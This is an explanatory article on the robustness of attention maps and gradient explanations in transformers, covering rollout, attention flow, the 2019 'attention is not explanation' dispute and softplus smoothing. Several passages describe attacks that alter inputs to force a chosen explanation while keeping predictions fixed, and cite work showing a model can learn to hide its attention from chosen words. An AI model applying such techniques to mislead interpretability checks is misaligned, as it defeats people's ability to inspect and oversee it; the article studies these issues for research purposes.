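# Attention maps as explanations: do robustness techniques for gradient explanations carry over to them?

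## Attention, gradients and what it means for an explanation to be robust

A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of pieces and computes, at each stage, how much information each piece should draw from every other. These amounts are called attention weights. People often display them as a heatmap over a sentence or picture, called an attention map, to explain a prediction. An older family of explanations uses gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Gradient explanations can change completely when someone alters the input too slightly for a viewer to notice, even if the prediction stays the same. Several techniques reduce this problem. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that these techniques often don't make attention maps more robust when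 the model uses the standard form of attention.

### Softmax attention

The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) in text and square patches in images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that an almost unmodified transformer can classify pictures using patches in place of words. An image of H × W pixels cut into P × P patches gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 × 224 image in 16 × 16 patches becomes 196 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

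The usual form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. From each token's vector the model computes three more, using matrices it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match. The value holds the content that a token passes on. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the attention weights are

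A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of each query and key. Softmax works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so every weight is positive and each row sums to one. A token's output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that token's row of A.

Suppose the input has three tokens, "the", "plot" and "drags", with d = 4. In the row for "drags", the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "plot" and (1, 1, 1, 1) for "drags". The dot products are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, whose exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, with a total of 11.11. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the key of "plot" changes so that its score rises from 1 to 1.5, the weights become 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57. The other two tokens lose weight even though their scores are unchanged,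 because the row has to sum to one.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. Without the division, the weights in the first calculation would have been much more lopsided, at 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867.

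Attention entropy puts a number on that lopsidedness. For a row of weights a₁ to aₙ it is

H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Entropy is highest, at ln n, when all n tokens get the same weight, and zero when one token gets all the weight. Softmax with finite scores can bring it close to zero, but never exactly there. The row 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the lopsided row has an entropy of 0.44.

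An attention head is one such computation with its own matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs, and then passes each token through a small feed-forward network. The model stacks many of these layers, and the base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads. To get a single prediction from a whole sequence, they put an extra learned vector, the classification token, in front of the patches and attach the classifier to its final state. The classification token's row of A is therefore an obvious thing to plot.

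It is one of many candidates, though. With 197 tokens, each head produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, and the 144 heads together produce about 5.6 million for one image. A heatmap over the patches needs only 196 numbers, so someone has to choose which heads and layers to include and how to combine them, and different choices give different maps.

### Attribution and the gradient map

An attribution is a score for each part of the input, whether word, token or patch, that states how much the part counted towards a prediction. An attention map is one kind of attribution, and the plain gradient map is another. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for image classifiers by differentiating the score of a class with respect to the input image. With S(x) for the score of the predicted class, the normalised version that Ghorbani, Abid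 and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use is

Iⱼ(x) = |∂S/∂xⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

so that the scores of all features add up to one. Nobody can nudge a word by a small amount. For text, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, therefore differentiate with respect to each token's vector and add up the absolute values of its entries.

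A pixel's gradient measures how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed a little. This is narrower than the description in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which says the network is "looking at" a pixel with a large gradient. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a feature that contributes to the output but has zero gradient. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole rise.

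A gradient describes how a model's output responds to small changes around one input. In a linear model, it equals the model's weights at every input, so the explanation map never changes. In a deep network, the function curves, so the gradient can point in a different direction a short step away. The rate at which it changes is the input curvature, which most stabilising techniques try to lower. An attention weight is an intermediate result in computing the prediction, not a derivative of it, so a technique that stabilises gradients is not guaranteed to stabilise attention.

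### Robustness as a worst case

Ghorbani and colleagues motivate robustness with a pathology image. A model classifies it as malignant, and the map highlights a region. A second image, which looks identical and gets the same label, yields a map that highlights a different region. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy would have reason to distrust both. They turn this into a search for the change δ that maximises

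D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted label

Here D is some measure of the difference between two maps, and the first condition means that no pixel's value changes by more than ε. An explanation is robust at x if no permitted δ changes it much.

A "small" change has to be defined differently for text. Ivankay and colleagues allow a word to be replaced only by a near neighbour from a table of synonyms, with the same part of speech, and they cap the share of words that may change. In one of their examples, a news item about Romania offering the US military a base, the attack replaces "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The model's confidence in the category "World" goes from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between a gradient method's word scores for the original and altered texts falls to −0.07. The same attack also replaces "rumsfeld" with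 "clinton", which few readers would call a synonym. This objection applies more to text attacks than to image attacks, since a reader can notice every replacement.

The condition on the prediction also varies from paper to paper. Ghorbani and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues require the label to stay the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, consider this too loose because a model can keep its label while its score for that label shifts considerably, and a change in the map that reflects this shift is not an error. They require the score itself to stay within a fixed distance, and they average over the inputs that meet this condition, whereas the others take the maximum. Mehrpanah and colleagues subtract a penalty for changes in the model's log-probabilities instead of imposing a hard condition. The penalty's coefficient is 0.0001, so a change of 10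 in the log-probabilities would subtract only 0.001 on a scale that runs to 2, which constrains the prediction only weakly.

For a large network, nobody can compute the true maximum. Researchers run an iterative search and report the largest change it found, so every published figure is a lower bound on the real sensitivity. The result also depends on the length of the search. Mehrpanah and colleagues used 10 steps against gradient maps and 50 larger steps against attention maps, because attention maps tended to give smaller numbers, so their figures for the two kinds of map are not directly comparable.

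Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether robustness is a property of the explanation method or of the network. Kiourti and colleagues want a measure that exposes weaknesses in the method but not those in the network. Nielsen and colleagues report research that traces fragile maps to the network, for instance to its jagged decision boundaries. Since most of the stabilising techniques change how the network is trained, it is useful here to assess the network and method as a pair.

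### Measuring how far a map moved

Rank correlations and top-k overlap are common measures of how much an explanation changes. Rank correlations compare the order of the features before and after the change. Spearman's ρ, for d features, is 1 − 6Σ(Rᵢ − R̃ᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1)), where Rᵢ and R̃ᵢ are the ranks of feature i before and after. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of features that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers τ for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps. Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest features remain in the top k, and otherwise ignores their order.

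The third family is distance. Mehrpanah and colleagues scale both maps to unit length and measure the distance between them, which is 2 sin(α/2) for an angle α between the maps. Their sensitivity, R, is the largest such distance (less the penalty above), and a lower R means a more robust explanation. They scale the maps because people normalise maps before looking at them, which leaves only direction visible. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) defends top-k overlap for much the same reason. R can reach 2 if two maps point in opposite directions. Attention weights are never negative, so the angle between two attention maps is at most 90° and their distance cannot exceed √2 ≈ 1.41.

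Suppose a map over four features changes from (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15), so the ranks change from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. By comparison, a much flatter map could reverse completely, from (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) to (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28).

| Measure | Peaked map | Flat map |
|---|---|---|
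| Spearman's ρ | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Top-2 overlap | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Distance at unit length | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The flat map did far worse on the first three measures, but it moved about a third as far by distance. Both results are valid, but high-entropy attention maps resemble the flat one, so a paper that reports only rank correlations can make them seem more fragile than they would look to someone viewing the heatmap.

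None of these robustness measures tests faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model used. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust but worthless as an explanation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) therefore scores robustness and faithfulness with separate tests.

### Four operations under the name "perturbation"

Papers on attention use "perturbation" and "adversarial" for four different operations, which makes it easy to cite a result about one operation as evidence about another.

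Under the definition above, the experimenter changes the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed. The model recomputes its attention weights for the new input, and the experimenter measures how much the attention map changes.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) changes a model's attention weights while keeping the text and the parameters fixed, then measures the output. The models are mainly recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, with a softmax attention layer on top. For one negative film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste". A substitute set highlighted "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. The experiment helps assess whether the weights explain the prediction, but it doesn't test whether slightly rewording the review would change the weights.

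The next experiments in this dispute altered the model's parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objected that substitute weights chosen separately for each review do not show that any trained model would produce them. According to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), they trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the first one's. The input again stayed the same. Nielsen and colleagues describe another test that alters parameters, in which the experimenter replaces the learned values with random numbers. A map that stays the same fails this test, because it evidently did not depend on what the model had learned.

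Adding random noise to the input tests robustness, but less severely than a directed search does. Ghorbani and colleagues use it as a baseline, moving every pixel up or down by ε at random. A map that shifts a lot under such noise is not robust, but one that stays stable may still change under a search for the worst direction. SmoothGrad also adds noise, but it does so to compute an explanation rather than test one, averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an input. Noise tests also require checking that the prediction has not changed, even when the noise looks negligible. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A map that changed on those copies may have changed only because the prediction did.

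## How attention weights become explanations, and the dispute over what they show

Attention maps became popular partly because they require no extra computation. A model already computes attention weights for every prediction, so there is no need to calculate gradients or rerun the model with words deleted. The weights in each row are also positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of credit for the prediction, divided among the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe the usual interpretation as a ranking, in which items with higher weights mattered more to the output.

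An attention weight determines only how much a token's value vector counts in a weighted average, regardless of what the vector contains. A token with a large weight therefore contributes almost nothing to the average if its value vector is near zero.

In a deep model, the vector at each position also gradually mixes in information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate the extent of this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer transformer for text. The word at a given position contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed the most at 30% of positions. A trained linear map could still recover the original word from 93% of the last-layer vectors, so the words remain identifiable. But a last-layer attention weight on "plot"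 applies to a vector that also contains information from other words.

### Building the map

Suppose a model has two layers, one head and two tokens, and its classifier reads the final state of token 1. The attention matrices, written row by row, are

A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

The simplest map is raw last-layer attention, which is row 1 of A₂ and gives each token 0.5. With several heads, one can average their matrices first. One can also average over layers, which here gives (0.65, 0.35). Brunner and colleagues object to methods that add up attention to a position across layers, because the position can hold a different mixture of words in each layer.

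Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace the weights back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, has to allow for residual connections, the shortcuts by which each layer adds its input to its output. It does so by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix I, in which every token keeps all of its own content:

Ā = 0.5A + 0.5I

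In the example this gives Ā₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and Ā₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]. Rollout multiplies the matrices, with the later layer on the left. Row 1 of Ā₂Ā₁ is

(0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8) = (0.725, 0.275)

Each product represents one route through the network. Content from input token 1 reaches the final state of token 1 directly (0.675) or through token 2 (0.05), and rollout adds the two. The map now gives token 1 much more weight than token 2, although the raw last-layer weights were equal. Much of this difference comes from the assumption that the residual connection carries exactly half of the content. Multiplying A₂ and A₁ without the identity would give (0.6, 0.4).

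Attention flow, their second method, treats each entry of Ā as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from the final state to each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For input token 1, the two routes carry min(0.75, 0.9) = 0.75 and min(0.25, 0.2) = 0.2, for a total of 0.95. For input token 2, they carry 0.1 and 0.25, for a total of 0.35. The totals need not sum to one because each is calculated separately.

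| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, last layer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean over layers | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Rollout | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Flow, rescaled to sum to one | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Flow requires far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity as O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, d²n⁴ is about 466,000 times dn².

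"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested the maps on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. It compared them with how much the probability of the correct answer changed when each word was replaced with a blank. In the last layer, the average Spearman correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage nearly disappeared on a pretrained language model fine-tuned for sentiment, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across 100 sentences. Rollout probably reflects each word's influence on the prediction better than raw attention does in a small model with a clear-cut task, but these results offer little support for a general claim.

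None of these maps depends on the class being explained. If an image contains a cat and a dog, rollout returns the same heatmap for both labels. Chefer and colleagues address this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They compute a relevance score for each attention head by passing the output score backwards through the network, combine it with gradients, and remove negative contributions at each layer. They left attention flow out of their comparisons because it was too slow.

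A later method from the same group uses the attention weights in place of the relevance scores. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, write its matrix for each layer as

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A)⁺ ⊙ A

∇A holds the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight, the plus sign sets negative derivatives to zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The method then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. Suppose the last-layer weights for token 1 are (0.5, 0.5) and the derivatives of the "cat" score are (2, −1). The row becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0). If the derivatives for "dog" are the opposite, (−2, 1), the row becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.5), so the two labels now have different maps.

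Gradient-weighted attention combines attention weights with gradients. A training technique that stabilizes gradients could therefore make this map more robust without changing how the attention weights behave, so a robustness result for it doesn't show whether raw attention or rollout would also become more robust.

### The exchange of 2019

Jain and Wallace require that attention weights, to count as an explanation, agree with other measures of importance, and that substituting different weights change the prediction. Their main model passes the text through a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads it in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states.

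Attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients. The mean Kendall's τ was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, and 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. It rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately. They concede that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But such noise should have lowered all of the correlations, and gradients correlated considerably better with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is deleted, than attention did with either.

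For the second requirement, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small even when one word had held most of the weight, and for the "waste" review it was 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words identify the condition and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

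Serrano and Smith ran a less demanding test, asking only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the hidden states, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence for attention's ranking. But removing the highest weight didn't change the predicted class in the vast majority of cases.

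They then removed weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. One ranking used the attention weights, another used the gradient of the output with respect to those weights, and a third used the product of the two. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, though the product still often needed the fewest removals. The product is also the main component of the gradient-weighted maps later developed for transformers.

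In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument from substitute weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the model combines 179 weights into a single number, and they argued that it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number. They also argued that attention may offer one valid explanation among several, and they proposed four tests for when it can be used as an explanation.

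"Attention is not not Explanation" first fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. If the model does just as well, its attention layer contributed little, and the dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On AG News, F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper dropped both news datasets for this reason.

They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without a deliberate search for different ones. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the condition already differed widely between runs, so finding very different substitute weights for those patients is less impressive. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, the weights varied surprisingly little.

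Their diagnostic test passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The last test used the trained adversary described earlier, whose weights they also passed to the simpler network.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
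|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

*F1 scores from Wiegreffe and Pinter.*

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four datasets. The network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on IMDb and SST, but no worse on the anaemia data. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words are useful. This doesn't quite show that the LSTM relied on those words, because the test measures their usefulness to a different network.

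On IMDb, one of the paper's adversaries reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905. So a single trained model can reproduce another's predictions with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should concern anyone looking for one true explanation in the weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* tried the same training method on question answering and on inference between sentences, where it failed to produce different attention.

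I think attention carries some information about importance, but it's a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction.

### What attention leaves out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare attention mathematically with explanations based on gradients and on perturbing the input. A single attention layer is enough to see where the three kinds differ. Let aᵢ be the weight on token i, and cᵢ the score the classifier would give if it saw only that token's value vector. With a linear classifier the output is

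s = Σ aᵢcᵢ

An attention map reports aᵢ and ignores cᵢ. Suppose instead that we delete token i and rescale the remaining weights. The output then falls by

aᵢ(cᵢ − s) / (1 − aᵢ)

This depends on how far the token's own score is from the overall score, and it can be negative. To get the gradient with respect to the token's vector, assume that the query is fixed and that no encoder has mixed the tokens beforehand. Writing zᵢ for the token's attention score before softmax, the gradient is

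aᵢ[∇cᵢ + (cᵢ − s)∇zᵢ]

The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets. All three explanations contain aᵢ, which is why they often agree to some extent, but the attention map contains only aᵢ.

In the earlier example, the attention weights were 0.09 for "the", 0.24 for "plot" and 0.67 for "drags". If the tokens' own scores are 0, 1 and −2, the output is 0.24 − 1.34 = −1.10. Deleting "plot" lowers it by 0.66, to −1.76, while deleting "drags" raises it by 1.83, to 0.73. The two words have opposite effects on the output, which an attention map cannot show because attention weights are never negative.

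The same formula explains much of what Jain and Wallace found. If every cᵢ has the same value c, then s = c for any weights that sum to one, so neither shuffling the weights nor searching for adversarial ones changes s. A recurrent encoder can push a model towards this state by spreading the decisive information over many hidden states. Serrano and Smith found signs of this. Their recurrent models often kept the same prediction until most of the weights were removed, while the predictions of models without an encoder changed after far fewer removals. Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so we should expect the same problem in them, although neither paper tested a multi-layer transformer.

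Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to address the cause of this problem by keeping each hidden state close to the vector of the word it came from. One of their methods penalizes the distance between the two vectors, and another also trains the model to predict masked words. They report that such methods make the attention of recurrent models more credible as an explanation. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model can learn to keep its attention away from chosen words while retaining its accuracy.

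### When the output does not determine the weights

Brunner and colleagues showed that different attention weights can give exactly the same output in transformers as well. A head's output for one token is aT, where a is the row of attention weights for that token and T is a matrix with one row of content per token. The rank of T, meaning the number of independent directions its rows span, cannot exceed the length of the value vectors, dᵥ. If the sequence has more than dᵥ tokens, some rows of T are linear combinations of others. A non-zero vector ã then exists with ãT = 0, and adding it to a doesn't change the output.

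To be valid, the new weights must also sum to one and be non-negative. Summing to one removes one more direction, leaving at least n − dᵥ − 1. Non-negativity limits only how far the weights can move. Softmax weights start out strictly positive, so a small step is always possible.

If each value vector has a single entry, equal to 1 for "the", 2 for "plot" and 3 for "drags", the weights (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) give an output of 0.09 + 0.48 + 2.01 = 2.58. Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights keeps their sum the same, because its entries sum to zero, and keeps the output the same, because 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The weights (0.21, 0, 0.79) and (0, 0.42, 0.58) therefore also give 2.58, and the weight on "plot" could be anything from 0 to 0.42. In BERT the value vectors have 64 entries, so for a head reading 197 tokens, each row of attention weights would have at least 132 independent directions of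 change that leave the output the same.

To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that T cancels out. In the example, the effective weights are (0.18, 0.37, 0.55). They produce the same output but sum to about 1.1 rather than 1, and in other cases some weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes efficient attention as an alternative that remains a probability distribution. Effective attention can highlight different tokens than raw attention does. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the token that separates two pieces of text. This peak disappears in effective attention, so most of that weight was not affecting the output.

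Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof does not account for how attention weights are computed. A head computes its scores as products of queries and keys, so the rank of its score matrix cannot exceed the length of the key vectors. Many substitute weights would need a score matrix of higher rank, so the head could not produce them with any choice of queries and keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, built 1,000 substitute matrices for each, and found that all of them needed a higher rank than the head allows. Because they generated the substitutes at random, this shows that the head cannot produce typical ones, but does not rule out every one. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues implied, but not always unique.

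Attention weights are "not unique" in the sense that someone who sees only a head's output cannot work them out. Given the input and the trained parameters, the model still computes the same weights every time. Non-uniqueness matters for robustness because the weights can change without affecting the output, so a stable output does not guarantee stable attention. It does not establish whether the weights do change when someone edits the input.

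### Altered weights and altered inputs

Almost all the experiments in this dispute kept the input fixed. Leave-one-out and the blanking test of Abnar and Zuidema do change it, but only to score each word's importance. Neither measures whether the attention map for the altered text resembles the original map.

This work doesn't establish that attention maps are fragile under small input changes, although later papers cite it as evidence that they are. The substitute distributions were set by hand, and the model might never produce them for any similar input.

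The word "fragile" also has two opposite senses here. In a section called "Attention is Fragile", Tutek and Šnajder randomly permute trained attention weights and measure the model's performance. They consider this kind of fragility good, because a prediction that stays the same however the weights are rearranged cannot depend much on them. In robustness research, fragility is bad, because a fragile explanation changes too much between similar inputs. A model could be fragile in the first sense and robust in the second if its prediction depended closely on its attention weights and those weights hardly changed between similar inputs. Experiments that search over inputs give a more direct answer, and most of them came from other groups.

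### After the dispute

Transformers have since replaced the recurrent models studied in the 2019 exchange for most language tasks, and the methods for interpreting attention have also changed. For image transformers, Cui and colleagues describe gradient-weighted attention as the framework that many later methods build on, and they still use it as their baseline in 2026.

They ask why it discards negative gradients. When they keep them, an image containing two animals gives a map with positive values on the animal in question and negative values on the other. On images with only one object, the maps are poor. They suggest that all 1,000 classes then draw on the same region, so the gradient has no clear alternative to point towards. Taking absolute values instead highlights the objects but does not distinguish between classes. The handling of negative gradients thus changes the explanation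 considerably, even though the model and its attention weights stay the same.

In generative language models, unlike image transformers, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with an unmasked model, warn that this restriction will bias rollout and flow toward the beginning of the text, and they recommend first correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

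The effect can be large. For example, a 12-layer model might process two tokens, with the first able to attend only to itself and the second splitting its attention equally between both in every layer. After averaging with the identity, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer, which leaves 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03 after 12 layers. Rollout attributes the other 97% to the first token, even though the second token never attends more to the first than to itself.

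## Why gradient explanations are unstable, and the techniques that reduce it

A gradient map is a first derivative of the model's score, so second derivatives determine how quickly it changes. These form the Hessian, a matrix H whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for feature i changes as feature j moves. For a small input change δ,

∇S(x + δ) ≈ ∇S(x) + Hδ

Suppose a model has two features and the score S = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 5x₁x₂. At (0, 0) the score is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0.5), so the first feature ranks higher. At (0.1, −0.1) the score is still 0, because 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, but the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the ranking reverses. The Hessian H has zeros on its diagonal and fives off it, so the change in the gradient is Hδ = (−0.5, 0.5). If the coefficient of x₁x₂ were 0.5 instead of 5, the gradient after the same step would be (0.95, 0.55), and the first feature would still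 rank higher.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound from this by adding up the changes along a path from the original input to the altered one. If the Frobenius norm of H (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H*, the map can change by at most H* times the length of the path. In the example, H* is √50 ≈ 7.07 and the straight path is 0.141 long, so the map can change by at most 1.0, and it actually changes by 0.71.

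This bound limits the absolute change in the gradient, but the sensitivity R depends only on direction, and even a small change can turn a short gradient a long way. If the gradient had started at (0.1, 0.05), the same Hδ would have changed it to (−0.4, 0.55), which points in a very different direction. A small Hessian therefore guarantees a stable direction only if the gradient doesn't shrink along with it.

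### Forcing a map of the attacker's choice

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for input changes that disrupted a map, whatever the new map looked like. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. They took a target map hᵗ from a second image, then altered the first image x by gradient descent to minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

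where x′ is the altered image, h its explanation and g the network's vector of outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. After a few thousand steps, a picture of a dog had the explanation of a picture of a cat, and the alteration was hard to see.

They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a convolutional network for classifying photographs. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The manipulation also worked on more elaborate methods, including Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network using its own rules. Comparable attacks worked on three other architectures.

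The attack needed a workaround for ReLU networks. ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Gradient descent on the map therefore has no usable gradient, so Dombrowski and colleagues ran the search on a copy of the network with smooth activations, then checked that the finished image also fooled the original.

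To explain why the attack works, they consider all the inputs that give the same score. These form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient swings round as the attacker moves a short way along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there. For a network with softplus activations, which are smooth versions of ReLU with a sharpness β, they prove that

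‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| d(x, x′) ≤ βC d(x, x′)

Here n is the gradient scaled to unit length, λₘₐₓ is the greatest curvature of the surface near x, and d is the shortest distance between the two inputs along the surface. C is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem also requires the gradient's length to stay above a positive minimum near x, which rules out the short-gradient problem.

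Because n has unit length, this bound does apply to the map's direction. It's still hard to use as a guarantee. C could be large, and distance along a curved surface can be much longer than straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can be far apart by this measure. But the bound gives a reason to expect that lowering β will help.

### Smoothing the activations

Softplus and its slope are

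softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), with slope 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function of βx. As x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Over the same range, softplus's slope only moves from 0.475 to 0.525 at β = 1, but at β = 50 it moves from 0.007 to 0.993, nearly the same as ReLU's jump. The maximum of softplus's second derivative is β/4, which is 0.25 at β = 1 and 12.5 at β = 50.

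A deep network contains many of these units. Each one multiplies the gradient passing back through it by its slope, so a ReLU whose input crosses zero switches every gradient path through it on or off. With a low β, the same crossing changes the gradient only slightly.

One can replace ReLU with softplus before or after training. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues did this after training and only to compute the explanation, while the original ReLU network still made the prediction. They found that a β of about 1 works well. Lowering β recovered the original explanation from a manipulated image, and the smoothed map was considerably harder to manipulate when they attacked it directly. Computing the smoothed map takes a single forward and backward pass, the same as a plain gradient map.

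The drawback of replacing ReLU with softplus is that the explanation then describes a different function. At x = 0, ReLU outputs 0 and softplus outputs ln 2/β, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.014 at β = 50. Each layer passes these offsets to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a smoothed copy of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, had an accuracy of 10% at β = 1 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Guessing would achieve the same accuracy. The copy's sensitivity was 0.00, the best in their comparison. But if a network can't classify the images, its gradients don't explain how the original network classified them, however stable those gradients are.

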